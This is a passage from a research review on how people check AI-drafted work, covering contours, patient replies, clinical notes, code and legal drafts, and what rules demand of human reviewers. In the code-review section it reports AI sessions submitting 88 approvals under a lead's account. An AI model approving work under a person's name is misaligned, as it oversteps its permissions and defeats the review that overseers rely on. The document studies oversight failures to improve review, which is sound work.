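The two weights add up to about 1, so the final error is roughly a weighted average of the expert's error and the AI's. If the AI is 20 points too high and the expert would have been exactly right alone, the final answer is about 9 points too high. The weight on the AI's error, 0.44, is the nearest equivalent to the residual slope, which averaged 0.70 for the bladder contours in Essen.

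A pull of this size can change a decision. Suppose 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and the pathologist would have estimated this correctly without the AI, but the AI's estimate is 40%. Ignoring the constant, the equation gives 28.6% for the pathologist's estimate, so a sample that should have failed the threshold passes.

| | Average error, unaided | Average error, with AI | Weight on own estimate | Weight on AI's estimate |
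|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 points | 11.7 points | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 points | 12.2 points | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The AI reduced the average error, so relying on it helped overall. A weight of about half is also reasonable for advice that is independent and about as good as your own judgment. But the experts moved toward the AI's estimate even when it was worse than their own, though by less.

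In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and created one 38 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points with time pressure and 19 without it.

Rosbach and colleagues describe the 38 harmful switches as a 7% rate of automation bias. However, no group did the task twice without AI. People who look at an image again two weeks later will often give a different answer, and some answers near the 25% threshold would have crossed it anyway. The weight of 0.44 has a similar problem, because an expert's fresh estimate and the AI's estimate both tend to be near the true percentage. The equation would therefore give the AI some weight even if the expert had ignored it. The AI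 probably did influence the experts, but these figures may overstate how much.

The 7% could also understate the risk when the AI is wrong, because the researchers divided by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right.

The experts were more confident with the AI than without it, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence in an AI-assisted answer is therefore poor evidence that she reached it independently.

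Professional experience offered some protection. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. Experience made a much bigger difference in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which wrong suggestions cut very experienced radiologists' accuracy to 46%. Inexperienced radiologists did nearly as well as the experts when the suggestions were correct, but were right only 20% of the time when they were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

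### Replies to patients

Many hospitals now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) studied six radiation oncologists in *The effect of using a large language model*. The oncologists first wrote their own replies to messages from invented cancer patients, then edited replies drafted by GPT-4. Each handled 26 messages at each stage.

| | Oncologists' own replies | AI drafts | Edited drafts |
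|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 34 words | 169 words | 160 words |
| Agreement between oncologists (kappa) | 0.10 | – | 0.52 |

The edited replies covered much the same kinds of content as the drafts and differed clearly from what the oncologists wrote unaided. As with contours, people agreed with each other much more when they started from the same draft.

This isn't necessarily harmful. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the oncologists' own replies, and a busy doctor has little reason to delete a useful paragraph she wouldn't have had time to write. But the drafts were less likely to include instructions to come in or an explanation of what the doctor would do next. Chen and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have adopted the AI's assessment of the case instead of using the draft to express their own.

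The oncologists judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings, and a risk of death in one more. Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was. Chen and colleagues measured how the content changed, but did not report how many dangerous drafts were still dangerous after editing.

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages, four of which contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the errors were a misspelled medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

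In a study by the PcMED Project (*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*), 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, they missed two thirds of the errors. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

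For each faulty draft, at least 13 doctors missed the error but no more than nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four changed something and left the error in. An audit that counted edited drafts as reviewed would have included these drafts, even though the review had failed.

The study was small, no real patient depended on the answers, and serious errors were probably more common than in practice.

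In routine use, doctors can ignore a draft and write their own reply, and they often do. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians made little use of AI drafts in real-world pilots and nearly always needed to edit the ones they used. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a hospital outside the English-speaking world, clinicians chose to start from the draft 58% of the time. When they kept more than a tenth of the draft, about 86% of its text ended up in the final message. Simulations that make doctors start from a draft may therefore exaggerate AI's influence on a hospital's messages as a whole, though perhaps not on the messages where a doctor accepts the draft.

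### Clinical notes and missing information

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 draft notes, 31% had at least one verified failure. The companion paper, *One note in three* (2026), gives examples. One scribe recorded physical examination findings for a consultation held by telephone. Another left out the patient's answer about allergies, although the doctor was prescribing a drug.

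Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors in three earlier audits that Fox and colleagues cite. To find an omission, the doctor has to remember something from the consultation that isn't on the page. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about legal drafts, where nothing in the text indicates that a precedent is missing and the only way to find it is to redo the research.

People miss many omissions. In a small study in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), clinicians who checked AI summaries of medical documents without help found only about half of the omissions. But it is less clear that omissions are harder for people to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. AI checkers were more clearly worse at catching omissions. When Fox and colleagues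 gave them a sound note and a faulty version of it, the checkers scored the faulty one lower 79% to 94% of the time if it had added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time if it had an omission, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Review can still remove most errors under the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. This may be because such software often produces words that make no sense in context. A modern AI scribe's mistakes tend to read well. For example, a note might record that a heart tracing was done when the doctor had only arranged one.

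Clinicians edit the substance of AI-drafted notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edits to 200 notes. Of these edits, 40% involved tests, procedures and other orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication, and only 7% language and style. The sample included only edited notes, so it can't show how many faulty drafts went unchanged.

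Edits to clinical notes are no easier to interpret than edits to contours. The same group interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). Seventeen said they edited to correct inaccuracies, such as a spouse's organ transplant attributed to the patient. Twenty-five mentioned billing, legal protection or matching the wording to the evidence. A doctor who changes "it's not lupus" to "low suspicion for lupus" may be improving the note, protecting herself, or both.

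Editing habits also vary widely between clinicians. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed UK general practitioners, including 141 current users. Of these users, 41% said they corrected nearly all of their AI-drafted notes and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found a similar spread in actual edits, with one small group changing very little and another editing heavily.

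A correct note is also hard to define. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Some omissions may have been sensible, since a good note is shorter than the conversation. But the result suggests that a clinician-written note, like a hand-drawn contour, only approximates the truth.

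### Code and approval habits

Programmers usually submit changes as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the code joins the main program. AI agents now write many of these requests, and the approvals leave a detailed record, so code review is one of the best places to study how reviewers' habits change with experience.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews of AI-written pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The rise for AI-written code was more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the date, which makes better AI models a less likely explanation.

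This resembles the decline in editing at Imperial, and again carelessness or justified trust could explain it. Reviewers may also have become better at instructing the agents and so received better code. The typical request didn't get bigger, but size is a crude measure of difficulty, and approval rates alone can't show whether more bugs got through.

Other data suggest that reviewers aren't simply more lenient with AI code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. But AI tools also do a lot of the reviewing. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a person left a recorded review on 42% of the AI-written pull requests that received any review, compared with 47% of the human-written ones. People were the only reviewers on 8%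 of the AI-written ones, compared with 25% of the human-written ones. Some people may have looked at the code without leaving a comment.

An approval recorded under a person's name may not have come from that person. *Who Approved This?* (2026) studied a financial technology startup that began requiring approval for every pull request. AI sessions submitted 88 of the approvals under the lead's account. In two other cases, an engineer approved a change on the condition that someone fixed a misleading figure first. The platform recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix. A radiotherapy department that stores only a signature could similarly lose track of who approved a contour and on what conditions.

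None of these studies identified which code was faulty. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that did include a known error. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, can ask for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so careful users would also approve nearly all of them. In the experiment, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and swapped the command in one of each tester's permission requests for a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more requests.

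Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because it used the experiment to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. And people who reach 50 requests may differ from those who don't, so repetition may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%. Still, the experiment is some of the most direct evidence that people check less over a long run of harmless requests, and it fits the laboratory finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare.

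New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to Anthropic usage data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

Experience in a profession and experience with a particular AI tool seem to have opposite effects. Pathologists and radiologists with more years in their profession relied less on the AI, and physicians in Essen with more than two years of contouring experience corrected slightly more of the draft's error. But people who spend longer with a particular AI tool tend to approve more of its output and edit less. A senior clinician who has used the same contouring software for three years has both kinds of experience, and we can't tell from these studies which would matter more.

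### Legal drafts

The evidence on legal drafts consists mostly of individual court cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes one in which a lawyer's filing cited cases that didn't exist. Neither the lawyer nor the trial court caught them, and the court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated.

A lawyer can check whether a case exists by looking it up in a database, which takes far less time than contouring an organ. Invented cases still reach judges when nobody does this check. These examples can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many false citations lawyers removed before filing. They are also a biased sample of AI's legal errors, because an invented case is easier to detect than an overlooked precedent, which may never be noticed.

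### Where contouring is a good guide

Four features help explain which contouring findings should apply elsewhere. The table gives rough judgments, and individual cases will differ.

| | Can the reviewer see the error in the output? | Can she cheaply form her own answer? | How common are errors? | Does she find out later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ contour | Usually, against the scan | Partly | Small ones common, gross ones rare | Rarely |
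| Clinical target volume | Often not | No | Hard to define | Rarely, and perhaps years later |
| Tumour cell percentage | Only by looking at the tissue | Yes, roughly | Common in the experiment | Rarely |
| Reply to a patient | Wrong facts yes, missing warnings no | Often, if she reads the message first | Serious ones uncommon | Sometimes |
| Clinical note | Omissions no | Only while she remembers the visit | Common | Rarely |
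| Code | Sometimes | Often not | Varies widely | Often, through tests and failures |
| Legal draft | False citations yes, missing precedents no | Citations yes, the full argument no | Unknown | Sometimes, from an opponent or judge |

The evidence from contouring applies best to tasks where the answer lies on a scale and the reviewer can see the evidence, such as estimating tumour cells or measuring something on a scan. In these tasks, people can correct part of an error, so it makes sense to measure how much of it remains. Experts who see the same AI answer will probably also agree more, whether or not they become more accurate.

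For text and code, the miss rate is more useful than the residual slope. A doctor who moves a border 3 mm toward the right place has made the contour somewhat better, but a reply with the wrong vaccine advice usually stays wrong until someone corrects it. The closest contouring studies are the tests with planted errors, especially the one in which physicists overlooked ten missing slices. That gap was at least visible from the side, whereas a letter has no equivalent view that reveals a missing warning. Contouring studies may therefore make review look more effective than it is for text.

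The case for leaving small errors alone also applies only partly to other work. A radiotherapy department can calculate how much a 2 mm error changes the radiation dose. A doctor editing a written draft can tell that a clumsy phrase matters less than a wrong dose of medicine, but a single misplaced word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and she has no similar way to calculate the effect.

Good review may depend as much on how easily the reviewer can form her own answer as on whether she can see the error. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Plans probably give people more to disagree with, and some rejections must be matters of taste. A programmer also usually has her own idea of how a project should go, but may have none about an obscure command. By the same reasoning, a clinician who could draw the bladder herself is in a better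 position to review its contour than a physicist whose job doesn't include contouring.

Error rates differ so much between these fields that a miss rate from one is a poor guide to the risk in another. If reviewers missed half the errors in notes, and 31% of draft notes had exactly one, about 16% of approved notes would still contain an error. If reviewers also missed half the gross failures in organ contours, which affect 1.2% of contours, only 0.6% would remain faulty, and the contours would look far safer even though the reviewers were no better at catching errors.

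The main difference between reviewing code and reviewing contours is how often reviewers learn of their mistakes. A failed test can expose a bad approval within minutes, whereas a contour that misses part of a tumour may never be traced to the review. Faster feedback should help programmers learn which AI code to trust, so a rising approval rate is more likely to reflect justified trust in code than in contouring. But tests catch only the problems someone thought to test for, and the testers who approved a dangerous command got no warning beforehand.

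## What laws and professional guidance demand of human approval

Regulators and professional bodies rely on people to catch mistakes in AI drafts. Most of their rules on contouring software require someone to review the contours, and some also cover the reviewer's training and time. The rules rarely require evidence that reviewers catch errors.

### The Royal College of Radiologists

The Royal College of Radiologists gives the fullest advice on approval. Its main principle is that whoever approves an AI contour is ultimately responsible for its clinical use. This professional guidance builds on a UK law, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, under which departments set out who may do which tasks. Using AI doesn't change those legal roles.

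The College isn't quite consistent about delegation. It says that whoever approves a contour is ultimately responsible for it, even a radiographer or dosimetrist, but also that the clinical oncologist takes ultimate responsibility for every AI contour. It leaves each department to make clear who is responsible for checking and editing.

Besides the systematic checks, training and protected time described earlier, the College wants reviewers to spend longer on structures the software is known to draw badly. It suggests checklists, partly to document that a person did the review. It also wants departments to keep a fully manual route available in case the software fails, which makes it easier for a reviewer to reject a draft and have the contour drawn by hand.

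The College recommends re-testing the software at least once a year, and whenever the imaging system changes, on stored scans for which the department already knows how well it performed. An upgrade to the scanner's software, for example, can make the drafts worse. The College doesn't rely on reviewers to notice, because people may stop reporting an error that gradually becomes common, which it calls review fatigue.

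The yearly test measures the software's performance, not the reviewer's. The College wants monitoring to detect automation bias and lists deliberately introduced errors as one way to assess bias, but it doesn't require such a test or set an acceptable miss rate. A department could follow the advice just by comparing drafts with approved contours, which can't show how many errors reviewers miss. The College also suggests keeping a collection of faulty AI contours to train new reviewers, which would give a department most of the material for a test with known errors.

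### Guidance for developers and hospitals

*A joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline for development, clinical validation and reporting* (2024), from the European radiotherapy society and the American medical physicists' association, contains 19 statements to help people develop, validate and report on AI models. Hurkmans and colleagues chose its topics through a Delphi process, in which experts answer several rounds of questions to reach agreement. The guideline should help departments judge the quality of a draft, but reviewers may still check drafts from a well-validated model carelessly.

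In *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, De Biase, Sijtsema and colleagues (2024) list automation bias among the risks of AI target contouring and human oversight among the ways to reduce risk. Oversight can catch a target that is too large or too small, but telling people to oversee the software doesn't by itself stop them from trusting it too much. They also point out that a hospital that builds its own software takes on the legal duties a vendor would otherwise have. The hospital then has to control the quality of both the draft and the review.

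### NICE's temporary permission

In September 2023, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* allowed the NHS to use nine contouring products while their makers collected more evidence. It requires a trained professional to review every AI contour and edit it as needed.

NICE's committee thought the risk of AI contouring with review was likely to be low, because its clinical experts had reported no adverse events and it had found none in the published evidence. As with the incident databases, the lack of reports is only weak evidence of safety. The experts also advised that professionals would nearly always do some editing. This may be true of a whole set of organs, but by the end of the Imperial audit, staff were leaving 40% of individual contours unedited.

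As a condition of its permission, NICE required the companies to confirm each year that they were collecting evidence on the amount of editing, the dose to tumours and organs, the time that review takes, contouring errors and adverse events. NICE could withdraw its guidance if they didn't. The evidence period was to last up to three years, until September 2026. This evidence is useful, but NICE didn't specifically ask how many of the drafts' errors reviewers miss.

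The cost of the software may also press departments to shorten review. The products cost between £4 and £50 per plan. If a radiographer's time costs £65 an hour, the cheapest product has to save about 4 minutes per plan to pay for itself, and the most expensive about 47. NICE's experts expected savings of 10 to 30 minutes, worth roughly £11 to £33. On these figures, a department paying £50 would lose money, and it would be tempting to recover some of it by cutting review time.

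### Clearance and decision-support guidance in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates contouring software as a medical device. Its cleared products include Siemens' AI-Rad Companion Organs RT, which is also on NICE's list. The cleared use requires people to review, edit and accept the contours in suitable software, and limits the output to trained medical professionals. Review is therefore part of the product's intended use, but this requirement doesn't set a minimum review time or an acceptable miss rate.

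US law exempts some clinical decision support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on them. In its 2022 guidance on this software, the FDA warned that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, is more likely when software offers a single answer instead of several options, or when people have to act quickly. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 to be more permissive about some software that gives a single recommendation.

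The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so contouring products remain regulated devices under either version. The 2022 warning still fits them well, because an AI draft normally gives one border for each organ, and in online adaptive radiotherapy the reviewer has only minutes to correct it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on human oversight. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Contouring software will probably count as high-risk for this reason.

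Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, includes the full text of Article 14. Manufacturers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and spot when it goes wrong
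- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it safely.

The right to override the software is valuable, and contouring programs already make overriding easy. The provision on automation bias is weaker because it concerns awareness, and a reviewer can know about a bias and still have it. Reviewers can also notice that a draft is bad and still correct it too little, as the physicians in Essen did.

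When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act has no equivalent rule for medical devices, so one person's review of a contour can be enough.

The Act also places duties on "deployers", its term for organisations that use a system, and the International Bar Association expects most hospitals that use AI devices to count as deployers. Article 26 requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, though "support" could reasonably include it. Deployers must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months, or longer where the system's purpose calls for it. A recurrence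 caused by a contour that missed part of the tumour may take years to appear, so a hospital that kept logs for only six months would often lack them when investigating the error.

The Act doesn't explicitly require evidence that oversight works. Manufacturers must declare how accurate the software is, but not how accurate people are when they edit its output. The Act could be read more strictly, because a manufacturer must document that its product meets Article 14, and an assessor might ask how it knows that people can oversee the product "effectively". A test with planted errors would be good evidence, and the European Commission could ask for one in its guidelines on these articles.

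### When Article 14 will apply to medical devices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk rules for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and national oversight bodies. Article 14 therefore doesn't yet bind the makers of contouring software.

Many products may stay exempt after that date. If a manufacturer first sells a system in the EU before August 2028, the rules won't apply to it until its design changes significantly. Even a new copy bought by a hospital in 2029 could be exempt if the design was the same. Contouring software gets regular updates, so its exemption will depend largely on whether a retrained network counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, which could include software for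 some public hospitals.

The European Union also told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it can limit the Act's requirements because other product law already gives equal protection. For medical devices, the Commission could limit requirements such as Article 14, but not the hospital's duties in Article 26. Another change weakened the general duty to train staff. Organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Article 26 will still require the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent.

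*A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 to move medical device law to a different section of the Act's list of product laws, so that most of the Act would no longer have applied to devices directly. The July 2026 amendments made this change for machinery but not for medical devices. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) expresses the disappointment of the industry, which had wanted to deal with AI requirements through device law alone.

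The industry argues that two overlapping sets of rules add cost without making patients safer. Team-NB, which represents the organisations that assess devices, notes that the requirements would have moved into device law if the proposal had succeeded. But Gilbert, who has been researching the proposal with lawyers, told Medical Device Network that it was uncertain how, when or whether all of them would move. He singled out the requirements of Article 14 as "completely needed".

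### Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that rules like these can make matters worse by making faulty algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the person who checks them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that they ask people for oversight that the evidence suggests they can't reliably provide. Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead.

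This criticism partly applies to NICE's decision. NICE allowed products into use on the condition that people review the contours, without a measurement of how often those reviewers miss errors. But the permission was temporary and NICE required more evidence, which is closer to what Green recommends than permanent approval would have been.

Green was writing about government algorithms, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge can't check such a prediction when it is made, but a clinician can check a bladder contour against the scan. Editing removed most of the planted errors in the OSAIRIS experiment, so review clearly does some good in contouring, and Green's claim that people can't perform oversight is too strong for many organ contours. It is more convincing for clinical target volumes (CTVs) and for wrong inputs, where the reviewer often can't see the error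 in the contour. His demand for evidence applies in all these cases, because results varied so much between tasks.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for an accident despite having had only limited control. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. These cases show how blame can fall on the nearest person, but not how often it does.

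This could happen in contouring. In an invented case, an update makes the software draw some bladder contours 6 mm short. The department installs it without re-testing and gives a radiographer five minutes per patient. She notices one border looks wrong, moves it by 2 mm and approves the contour, leaving 4 mm of the error. Under the College's main principle she is responsible for the result, although the vendor introduced the error and the department skipped the test. The average physician in the Essen study would also have left about 4 mm of the error.

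The College also recommends protected review time and a proportionate evaluation of any retrained model, which would count against the department here. The AI Act puts duties on both manufacturers and hospitals. But *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026), an essay about AI that classifies bone marrow cells, argues that the Act doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the clinician, the developer and the hospital when a patient is harmed.

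There is still a good case for naming a responsible person. If nobody has to answer for a contour, everyone can assume somebody else has looked at it. A named approver has a duty to look at the contour and can reject a bad one. Gitau thinks the clinical expert should keep both the authority to decide and the accountability, but shares Bainbridge's worry about lost skill.

This defence depends on the approver having real authority. The physicists who approved the target with ten missing slices had the power to withhold approval but didn't feel entitled to use it. A radiographer with five minutes per patient has a similar problem, because she doesn't have the time that rejecting a draft would take. Holding her responsible is much fairer if she can send the case for manual contouring without being blamed for a delay.

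A department can hold a named approver responsible and still gather the evidence Green demands by measuring how many errors she misses. Elish's argument is a reason to use the results to fix workloads and software as well as to judge individuals.

### What each rule asks for

| | Approval or review | Competence | Time | Monitoring | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal College of Radiologists | Approver is responsible for each contour | Training in review, and manual skills | Protected time | Software, and signs of automation bias | Software at least yearly; testing reviewers is optional |
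| NICE | Professional must review each contour | Trained professional | Makers measure it, but no minimum | Errors and adverse events | Editing, dose and time, but not specifically missed errors |
| EU AI Act, for devices from August 2028 | Assigned people oversee the system | Competence, training and authority | Not mentioned, but "support" may include it | Hospital monitors the system and reports serious incidents | Software's accuracy, but not explicitly the reviewer's |
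| FDA condition for the Siemens product | People review, edit and accept contours | Trained medical professionals | Not in the condition | Not in the condition | Not in the condition |

The College's guidance places the most demands on reviewers, but departments have no legal duty to follow most of it. The AI Act will have legal force but is vaguer about what a reviewer must do.

A department could meet every requirement in this table and still employ someone like Ben, the invented reviewer who missed 70% of the harmful errors. He could have the right training and enough time, and sign every case. The yearly test would show that the software was performing as before, and his edit rate would look normal. The department would discover that he was missing harmful errors only if it ran the reviewer test, which the College leaves optional.

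## Ways to keep review independent of the draft

Testing reviewers would identify someone like Ben, but it wouldn't by itself stop him from missing errors. A department can also check each draft by a separate method, have somebody judge the scan before seeing the draft, or use software to show reviewers where to look. Most of the research is about software, and researchers have hardly tested the alternatives on contours.

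### Uncertainty maps

An uncertainty map uses colour to show which parts of a draft are most likely to need correction. One way to make such a map is to train ten networks on slightly different sets of patients and measure how much they disagree about each voxel. The map is blue where all ten agree and red where half of them put the voxel inside the prostate and half put it outside.

In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) gave maps like this to the four oncologists whose editing of the prostate and rectum differed so much. Each oncologist edited drafts for 35 patients, then edited the same drafts at least four weeks later with the map on the screen. With the map, they changed 50% fewer voxels in the least uncertain parts of the prostate CTV. The map seemed mainly to discourage editing outside the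 uncertain areas, whereas the researchers had expected it to draw attention to those areas. For one patient, the Dice score between an oncologist's edited CTV and the draft rose from 0.91 to 0.98.

Three of the four oncologists also saved between 0.7 and 2 minutes per patient (14% to 33%). There was no reference contour, so we don't know whether the edits they stopped making were necessary. The oncologists always worked with the map second, so they may have worked faster and edited less because they had seen the cases before.

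Maruccio, Simões and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation*, used a design that separates these explanations. Five people had each drawn the CTV by hand for ten rectal cancer patients. One of each patient's five contours, chosen at random, served as the "AI draft", and the uncertainty map showed the disagreement among all five. Six clinicians, who believed that AI had produced both, edited ten contours in each of two sessions, with the map shown for half of them.

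The maps made no difference. According to the study's abstract in *ESTRO 2026* (2026), the median editing time was 4.2 minutes in one condition and 4.1 in the other, and the amount of editing was similar. But between the first session and the second, two months later, the median time fell from 6.2 to 3.4 minutes and the amount of editing fell by more than half. Repetition alone could explain the time saved in the Swedish study, and perhaps the drop in editing too.

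The clinicians said they didn't trust the maps much and used them mainly to confirm what they already thought. They considered workload, mood, memory and anchoring more important. The drafts were good, so the maps could reveal little. Maruccio and colleagues think maps may be more useful for poor drafts.

Even if clinicians followed an uncertainty map perfectly, they would fix only the errors it shows. Eek, van Aalst and colleagues (2026), in *Potential of semi-automated uncertainty-guided segmentation to reduce editing effort*, simulated this for ten prostate patients by correcting the most uncertain voxels and leaving the rest alone. This halved the remaining editing but corrected only about half of the error in the target's dose.

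### Software that suggests which slices to check

Error-detection software can also rank slices by priority. In *Implementation of delineation error detection systems in time-critical radiotherapy*, Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues (2024) tested this with one oncologist and one radiotherapy technologist at a proton therapy centre in Delft. Their program ranked each organ's slices by a weighted mix of the AI's uncertainty, the dose and the actual error in the draft. The two clinicians chose the weights.

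The oncologist and the technologist normally went through an organ slice by slice, which helped them keep its three-dimensional shape in mind. Both found the suggested order tiring and confusing. The oncologist said that "jumping between slices is not logical", and the technologist partly went back to reading slice by slice. Both trusted the dose information more than the uncertainty scores. Only two people took part, so this is best treated as a warning about the design.

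Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues then simulated the review and editing of six organs in 42 head and neck patients:

| Slices reviewed | Number of slices | Time if jumping costs nothing | Time with 4 extra seconds per slice | Share of the error on those slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, in order | 140 | 17 minutes | – | 100% |
| Only those with errors, found by a perfect detector | 98 | 14 minutes | 21 minutes | 100% |
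| Only those above the organ's dose limit | 96 | 11 minutes | 17 minutes | 68% |

If each jump takes four seconds, even a perfect detector makes the review slower. Dose-based selection is faster but skips a third of the error, including 80% of the error in the brainstem. Much of the skipped error may be harmless because it lies on slices where the dose is below the limit. The simulated clinician never missed an error on a slice she looked at, so these figures don't measure whether the software would help real reviewers catch more errors. The researchers suggest presenting blocks of neighbouring slices, which might preserve some of the time saved.

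There is some evidence that directing people's attention helps them catch errors. In a *Medical Physics* paper on contour subregion error detection (CSED), which flags the part of a contour that looks wrong, reviewers assisted by CSED caught errors that conventional review had missed. However, those errors were in manual contours, and AI and people tend to make different mistakes, so the result may not carry over to AI drafts.

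### Less scrutiny where the software sees no problem

A tool that marks some areas as suspicious implicitly marks the rest as safe. One of the Swedish oncologists worried that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured region. The effect on the overall miss rate depends on how many errors the tool finds:

overall miss rate = s × miss rate in flagged areas + (1 − s) × miss rate elsewhere,

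where s is the share of errors that the tool flags. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of errors without the tool. With it, they miss only 10% of flagged errors but 60% of the others, roughly the rise in the experiment where mammogram readers looked for cancers that an AI had missed. If the tool flags 80% of errors, the overall miss rate falls to 20%. If it flags half of them, the rate rises to 35%. In this example, the tool has to flag more than 60% of errors to do any good.

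A department can avoid much of this problem by running the software after the reviewer has finished. She then can't skip something because the software didn't flag it, and the software can return to her anything that still looks wrong. But it no longer saves her time on the first look, and she may relax if she knows that another check will follow.

### Comparing the draft with a second model

If two contouring systems draw the same organ very differently, at least one of them is probably wrong. *Automatic detection of contouring errors using convolutional neural networks* (Rhee, Cardenas and colleagues, 2019) used a neural network's contours to check those from an older atlas-based system at MD Anderson. For head and neck organs other than the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, the check caught 99% of unacceptable contours when only major errors counted and 80% when minor errors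 counted too.

The group later used one neural network to check another in women's pelvic scans. Rhee, Anakwenze Akinfenwa and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system*, found that surface Dice with a tolerance of 1 to 3 mm separated good contours from bad ones best. A department can set the threshold to minimise mistakes of both kinds, or set it stricter so that fewer bad contours get through. With a 2 mm tolerance, the results were:

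| | Bad contours caught, best overall accuracy | Good contours flagged | Bad contours caught, stricter threshold | Good contours flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 90% | 1% | 95% | 3% |
| Rectum | 86% | 3% | 96% | 28% |
| Bladder | 79% | 3% | 95% | 28% |
| Uterus and cervix | 79% | 6% | 95% | 19% |
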